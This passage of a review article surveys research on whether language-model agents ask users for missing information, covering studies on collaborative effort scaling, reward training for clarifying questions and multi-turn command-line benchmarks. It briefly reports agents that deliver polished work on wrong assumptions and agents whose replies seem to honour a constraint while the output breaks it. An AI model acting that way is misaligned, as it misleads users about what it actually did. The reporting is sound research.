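| Tests with people in these papers | None with the retrained agents | None | 16 people |

An assistance game would make a difference in Counter Circuit only if the hidden part of the goal were how the person wants to share the work, because the agent already knows the recipe for onion soup. HSP already gives its simulated partners hidden preferences, but it rewards the new agent mainly for making soups, whatever the partner prefers.

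Suppose half of all people want to pass onions and half would rather cook alone. Those who want to pass put their first onion on the counter 80% of the time, and the others do so 20% of the time, perhaps to free their hands. After one onion on the counter, the probability that the person wants to pass is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2}=0.8$$

If the person also puts a second onion on the counter, and the same percentages apply, the probability rises to 94%. An agent rewarded for working the way the person prefers would then have a reason to take this person's onions and to let people with the other preference cook undisturbed. To train such an agent, researchers would need to know how often people with each preference actually put onions on the counter.

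## Do language-model agents work with people or finish the task without them?

In Overcooked, both cooks know the recipe, and moves are the only way a person can show how they want to share the work. A language-model agent is a system built on a large language model that can use tools, such as web search or a file editor, and exchange messages with a person. Someone who asks one for a travel plan or a bug fix often knows things the agent doesn't, such as their budget or how the program should behave. The agent can ask about these things, but it can also guess and deliver something that looks finished.

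For language-model agents, ignoring the partner means not asking for information, not using feedback, or finishing the product before the person has had a say in it. *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a data scientist who asks for an analysis of a coffee survey and gets a complete report with hundreds of lines of code. The report is based on wrong assumptions, which the scientist doesn't notice because there is too much to check.

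An agent can do such a task alone if the request contains everything it needs. Otherwise it can't reliably do what the user wants, but it can still try, unlike the cooks in Forced Coordination, who are stopped by a wall. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how much guessing hurts performance in a task where agents had to find the parts of a program that needed changing. Agents that couldn't ask questions scored 64.5 out of 100 with the original requests and 44.1 with vaguer versions.

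### Does extra effort from the user pay off?

Shen and colleagues propose a framework called collaborative effort scaling, which tracks how much more a person and an agent achieve together (their joint utility) as the person puts in more effort. User effort includes answering questions, reading the agent's work and checking its reasoning.

They divide the work into rounds, which change whenever the person or the agent hands over to the other. The simplest measure of user effort is the number of rounds the person leads, $E=|a^H|$. If $U_k^{(i)}$ is the utility reached by round *k* of task *i*, then over *N* tasks the overall utility *U* and the refinement gain *G* are

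$$U=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_k U_k^{(i)}\qquad G=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\max_k U_k^{(i)}-U_{k'_i}^{(i)}\Big)$$

where $k'_i$ is the round in which the agent produces its first draft. Suppose a travel plan scores 0.50 as a first draft, reaches 0.60 in the fourth round and ends at 0.45. It contributes 0.60 to *U* and 0.10 to *G*, although the user ends up with a worse plan than the first draft. Because *G* compares the first draft with the best one, it can never be negative, and a small positive value is weak evidence that feedback helped.

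The researchers tried the framework in Collaborative Gym, a 2024 environment in which a person and an agent can both act on shared work. The task was to plan a trip from a short request, such as five days from Omaha to Michigan. The agent could look up travel information, edit the plan and send messages to the user. GPT-4o simulated the users and had access to preferences that the agent had to find out. Another language model scored each plan on common sense and on the user's constraints.

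Researchers tested four models, each working alone and with a simulated user. A one-stage agent chose its next action directly, while a two-stage agent first decided whether to involve the user.

| Agent | Alone | First draft with user | Final plan with user | Best draft with user | Refinement gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One-stage** | | | | | |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 0.617 | 0.643 | 0.672 | 0.680 | 0.037 |
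| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.572 | 0.396 | 0.441 | 0.450 | 0.054 |
| GPT-4o | 0.518 | 0.483 | 0.479 | 0.507 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.482 | 0.498 | 0.496 | 0.534 | 0.036 |
| **Two-stage** | | | | | |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 0.617 | 0.647 | 0.665 | 0.681 | 0.034 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.637 | 0.687 | 0.040 |
| GPT-4o | 0.518 | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.544 | 0.047 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.482 | 0.514 | 0.498 | 0.539 | 0.025 |

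The final plan is the fairest comparison with the agent working alone, since the best draft benefits from several attempts. By that measure, working with a user raised Claude 4.0 Sonnet's score by about 0.05 in both versions. One-stage Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse with a user than without one, but the two-stage version did better. GPT-4o did slightly worse either way. Shen and colleagues write that Llama gained nothing from the user either, but their table shows a tiny gain, which may not mean much.

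In five of the eight rows, the final plan scored lower than the first draft. The differences are small, but the rounds of feedback after the first draft clearly didn't improve these plans much. Performance levelled off after about five rounds. In the logs, GPT-4o and Llama were more likely to get stuck repeating actions when they worked with a user.

The researchers also estimated that users who gave up after several rounds without progress would leave with plans 18% to 39% worse than if they had continued. Since the plans improved little after the first draft, most of this loss probably comes from users who gave up before seeing any draft, which was scored as zero. The two-stage agents lost more than the one-stage agents with every model, so an agent can also involve its user too much before producing a draft.

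The paper, *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents*, came out in 2026. Newer models have replaced all four that the researchers tested, so the sizes of these gains and the ranking may not carry over. A simulated user also never tires of answering, except where the researchers added a rule for giving up.

### When both partners are AI

A user can help an agent only if the two understand each other, and language models often fail at this even with copies of themselves. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on small mazes. Two agents each received a map with about half the squares hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move but could talk however they liked. The study paired AI with AI, so it applies to work with people only by analogy.

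A pair scored 1 if it reached the goal and a fraction if it got part of the way. If the shortest route took eight steps and the pair stopped two steps from the goal, it scored 0.75. The researchers also gave both half-hidden maps to one agent to test whether a model could combine the information without discussing it.

Nearly every model did worse in a pair than alone. Most could at least partly solve the mazes alone, and half were close to perfect when they saw the full map. Paired with copies of themselves, o3 averaged 0.88, Claude Sonnet 4 0.48 and GPT-4.1-mini 0.39. In one failed game, an agent gave the row before the column and its partner read the numbers in the opposite order.

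Results also depended on which model spoke first. The pair averaged 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation with GPT-4.1-mini and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini opened. o3 usually began by explaining its coordinates and describing its whole map. When the weaker model opened vaguely, o3 tended to copy that style and plan only a step or two ahead.

This suggested a remedy that the researchers call relay inference, in which a strong model starts the conversation and a weaker one takes over. A single opening message from o3 substantially raised the scores of two weaker models. The longer the weaker models had been talking before o3 joined, the less it helped.

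The agents had to work together in these mazes, so their low scores show that they shared information poorly, not that they preferred to work alone. The analogy with people is closest in the opening message, which a person usually writes and which is often vague. A model that copies this vague style might fail to check what the person meant. But people may notice a misunderstanding sooner than another model would, and the study can't show whether they do.

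### Rewarding the agent for asking

Training can discourage language models from asking questions. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue that developers mostly reward a model for each response separately, which favours direct answers. In one of their examples, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words but doesn't specify several details. One response guesses the details wrongly, and another asks about them. An immediate reward for task success gives both responses zero, because the first contains an incorrect program and the second contains none.

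Wu and colleagues instead reward a response for where it leads. They simulate the next few turns with a language model playing the user, then score the whole conversation. For a response *m*, a conversation so far *h* and a user's goal *g*, the reward is

$$\mathrm{MR}(m\mid h,g)=\mathbb E_{f}\big[R_{\text{task}}(h,m,f;g)-\min(\lambda n,1)+R_{\text{judge}}\big]$$

where *f* is a simulated continuation, *n* is the amount of text in the conversation, λ sets the penalty for length, and $R_{\text{judge}}$ is another model's rating of how well the agent engages the user. A good question can now earn a high reward because it leads to a better answer later.

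They trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. In simulated conversations, the trained model solved 13% of coding problems, compared with 11% for the prompted model, and 16.5% of maths problems, compared with 12.5%. The difference in interactivity ratings was much larger, at 92 out of 100 compared with 62 on a writing task, but the training had rewarded a similar rating.

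The writing task also included a comparison of this reward with immediate rewards, including one for task success alone. The reward for later turns gave the best results on quality, length and interactivity. However, the task-success reward both left out interaction and covered only one response, so the comparison can't show whether rewarding success at the end of the conversation would have been enough.

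The trained model asked more clarifying questions, including more unnecessary ones. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, and on about 28% of the unambiguous ones, up from 10%. The gap between these rates still widened from about 7 to 25 percentage points, so the model had also become better at telling when to ask.

In a study with 201 people writing documents, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. Some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given. Everyone had to take at least eight turns, so the study can't show whether people in a hurry would have tolerated the questions.

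Sun and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. They trained a 36-billion-parameter model on software and web research tasks, with simulated users who knew the full request and had preferences about questions, such as wanting them only at the start. The full reward was

$$R=R_{\text{task}}+R_{\text{effort}}+R_{\text{preference}}$$

The effort term adds 0.05 points if every question is easy for the user. It subtracts 0.1 for each question the user can't answer and 0.5 for each one that would require extra work, such as reading code. The preference term adds 0.05 points for following the user's preferences and subtracts points for violating them.

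| Training reward | Task success: software / research | Low-effort sessions: software / research | Preferences followed: software / research |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.6 / 18.2 | 43.7 / 37.6 | 69.1 / 64.8 |
| Task alone | 56.8 / 25.5 | 42.5 / 39.6 | 57.4 / 48.2 |
| Task and preferences | 53.4 / 23.0 | 37.8 / 44.8 | 94.2 / 77.2 |
| All three | 56.3 / 26.6 | 75.6 / 47.7 | 89.3 / 76.9 |

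Task success was almost the same with the full reward as with the task reward alone. The full reward's extra terms mainly made the agent easier to work with. Biswas and colleagues found a similar result in Overcooked, where a teaming reward produced more handovers with about the same score.

The agent with the full reward asked 1.2 questions per session on the software task, up from 0.5, and most of the additional questions were easy to answer. It asked in every session with a vague request but seldom when the request was precise. Without the effort reward, the agent asked more and more questions that users couldn't answer or that made work for them, perhaps because it faced no penalty for asking them.

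The reward formula used in training partly explains this. It caps the total at 1, so an agent that fully solves a task gains nothing from the small bonuses, but one high-effort question can cut its reward roughly in half. The total also can't fall below zero, so once a failed attempt reaches zero, more bad questions don't reduce its reward further.

Thirty-three people with programming experience then tried the fully trained agent, the original model and GPT-5 in 300 sessions. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of its sessions, compared with 35% for the others, and people thought the number of questions was about right 79% of the time. They rated it 3.75 overall, against 3.45 for the original model and 3.79 for GPT-5. But the trained agent solved only 71% of the problems, almost the same as the original model's 70%, while GPT-5 solved 85%. It also asked more high-effort questions than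 the other two, so its restraint with simulated users didn't fully carry over to real people.

The participants could see the full problem and the correct fix, so they knew more than users usually do. The study also didn't include the agent trained on task success alone, so the direct comparison between the two kinds of reward comes only from simulated users.

### Which questions are worth asking?

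More recent training studies suggest that asking the right question is harder than asking often. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), giving the agent a bonus for trying to recover missing information didn't change its success on new tasks. When the researchers hid a detail such as a booking number, the trained agent already asked for it 76% of the time and nearly always got it. Hiding such details accounted for only about 1 point of a 12.7-point loss. The agent failed mostly because it didn't know which task requirement was still unresolved.

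*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rewards questions for how much they reveal about the user's true goal *G*:

$$r=\log P(G\mid x,q,a)-\log P(G\mid x)$$

Here *x* is the conversation so far, *q* is the question and *a* is the answer. The reward is about 1.6 bits if the answer raises the probability of the true goal from 25% to 75%, and zero if the answer reveals nothing about the goal. With this reward, the agent asked 1.3 clarifying questions per task instead of 4.2.

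*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) adds a similar reward to the usual one for a correct answer, but notes that the extra reward teaches nothing in training games where the agent never asks for clarification.

Learning to ask can bring large gains when the user holds most of the necessary information. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), which also used simulated users, training raised the share of the intended result that the models recovered by 45 to 58 points when they could choose how many questions to ask. The gain largely disappeared when they couldn't ask any, so most of it came from the questions rather than better guessing. The trained models still asked fewer questions when they chose the number than when the researchers fixed it.

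### Do newer models use what people tell them?

The best evidence on 2026 models comes from *RealCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 101 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands on a computer. In one mode, the agent received all the instructions at the start. In the other, a scripted user gave them gradually, made corrections and decided whether to allow risky actions.

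In one of the three agent programs Liu and colleagues used, the models passed 47.4% of tasks alone and 46.8% with the user. The agent working alone already had everything the user would have told it, so the similar scores mean that agents could do about as well when they had to collect that information along the way, not that the user added nothing. But about 18% of runs went from failure to success with the user, and a similar share went from success to failure. Liu and colleagues observed that models whose scores fell tended to start work on partial information without clearing up ambiguities.

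In 91% of successful runs with a user, the agent failed at least one check on how it had worked with that user. Each task contained six scripted situations, so even an agent that handled each one properly two-thirds of the time would fail at least one in about 91% of runs. Many of the checks concern safety and permission, which an agent could get wrong while otherwise working closely with its user.

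The agents passed 98.8% of the feedback tests in which the user made one change after another, but only 54.4% of those that required them to keep to an earlier constraint and 29.3% of those in which instructions from different turns conflicted. In many cases where the finished product broke a constraint, the agent had responded to it properly in the conversation, so a user who judged by the replies would have thought the agent had followed the constraint.

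In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. Something slowed the user's progress in 49.7% of them. In 42% of those cases, or about a fifth of all conversations, the user's request was vague and the model misread it. Users tried to fix the problem 78.7% of the time, most often by correcting the model or supplying missing information.

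Like the Overcooked players who carried the onions themselves, these users did some of the work of keeping the partnership going. The researchers judged that the person led in 72% of conversations, while the AI worked with little or no human involvement in 18%. That share rose to 59% when the task was making presentation slides. But these were ordinary chats, not sessions with Claude's agent products, where people may hand over more of the work. A language model labeled the conversations, using instructions the researchers had refined on only ten examples per label.

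Some people don't want to hand work over to an agent that could do it. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) reports that about a third of surveyed developers who used agents preferred to collaborate on a simple, low-risk task. Some wouldn't collaborate even on a difficult one.

### Should a better agent need its user less?

A more capable agent may ask fewer questions because it can read the user's files, recognise what people usually want and avoid mistakes that a weaker agent would need help to fix. GPT-5 asked fewer questions than the agent Sun and colleagues trained, and it solved more problems. In the travel simulation, Claude 4.0 Sonnet made better plans than GPT-4o or Llama and needed less text from the user.

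Whether an agent should ask depends on how much the answer would improve its chance of getting the result right. If a right result is worth *V* to the user and a question costs them *c*, asking pays when

$$V(p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}})>c$$

where *p* is the probability of a right result. Suppose *V* is 10 and *c* is 1. If a weak agent would improve from 50% to 90% by asking, the question is worth 4 and it should ask. If a stronger agent can work out the answer from the user's files and would only improve from 95% to 99%, the question is worth 0.4 and it should get on with the job.

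Making an agent more capable doesn't give it information that only the user has. If two people have the same files and make the same request but want different things, an agent that doesn't ask has to give one of them the wrong result. If the two preferences are equally common, it will be right half the time.

A test of the counter-argument should include two kinds of tasks. In half of them, the agent could find the missing information in the files. In the other half, the missing information would be a user preference that researchers assign at random and record nowhere the agent can look. Stronger and weaker models would attempt the same tasks with the same tools, both with and without the chance to ask. If stronger models ask less because they need the user less, they should ask fewer questions in the first half but keep asking in the second, whereas asking less in both would mean they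 had only become more confident in their guesses.

The test would also need real people who were free to stop at any time. Researchers would have to count the time people spent checking and correcting the finished work, as well as answering questions, because an agent that never asks questions may only delay the user's work until the end.
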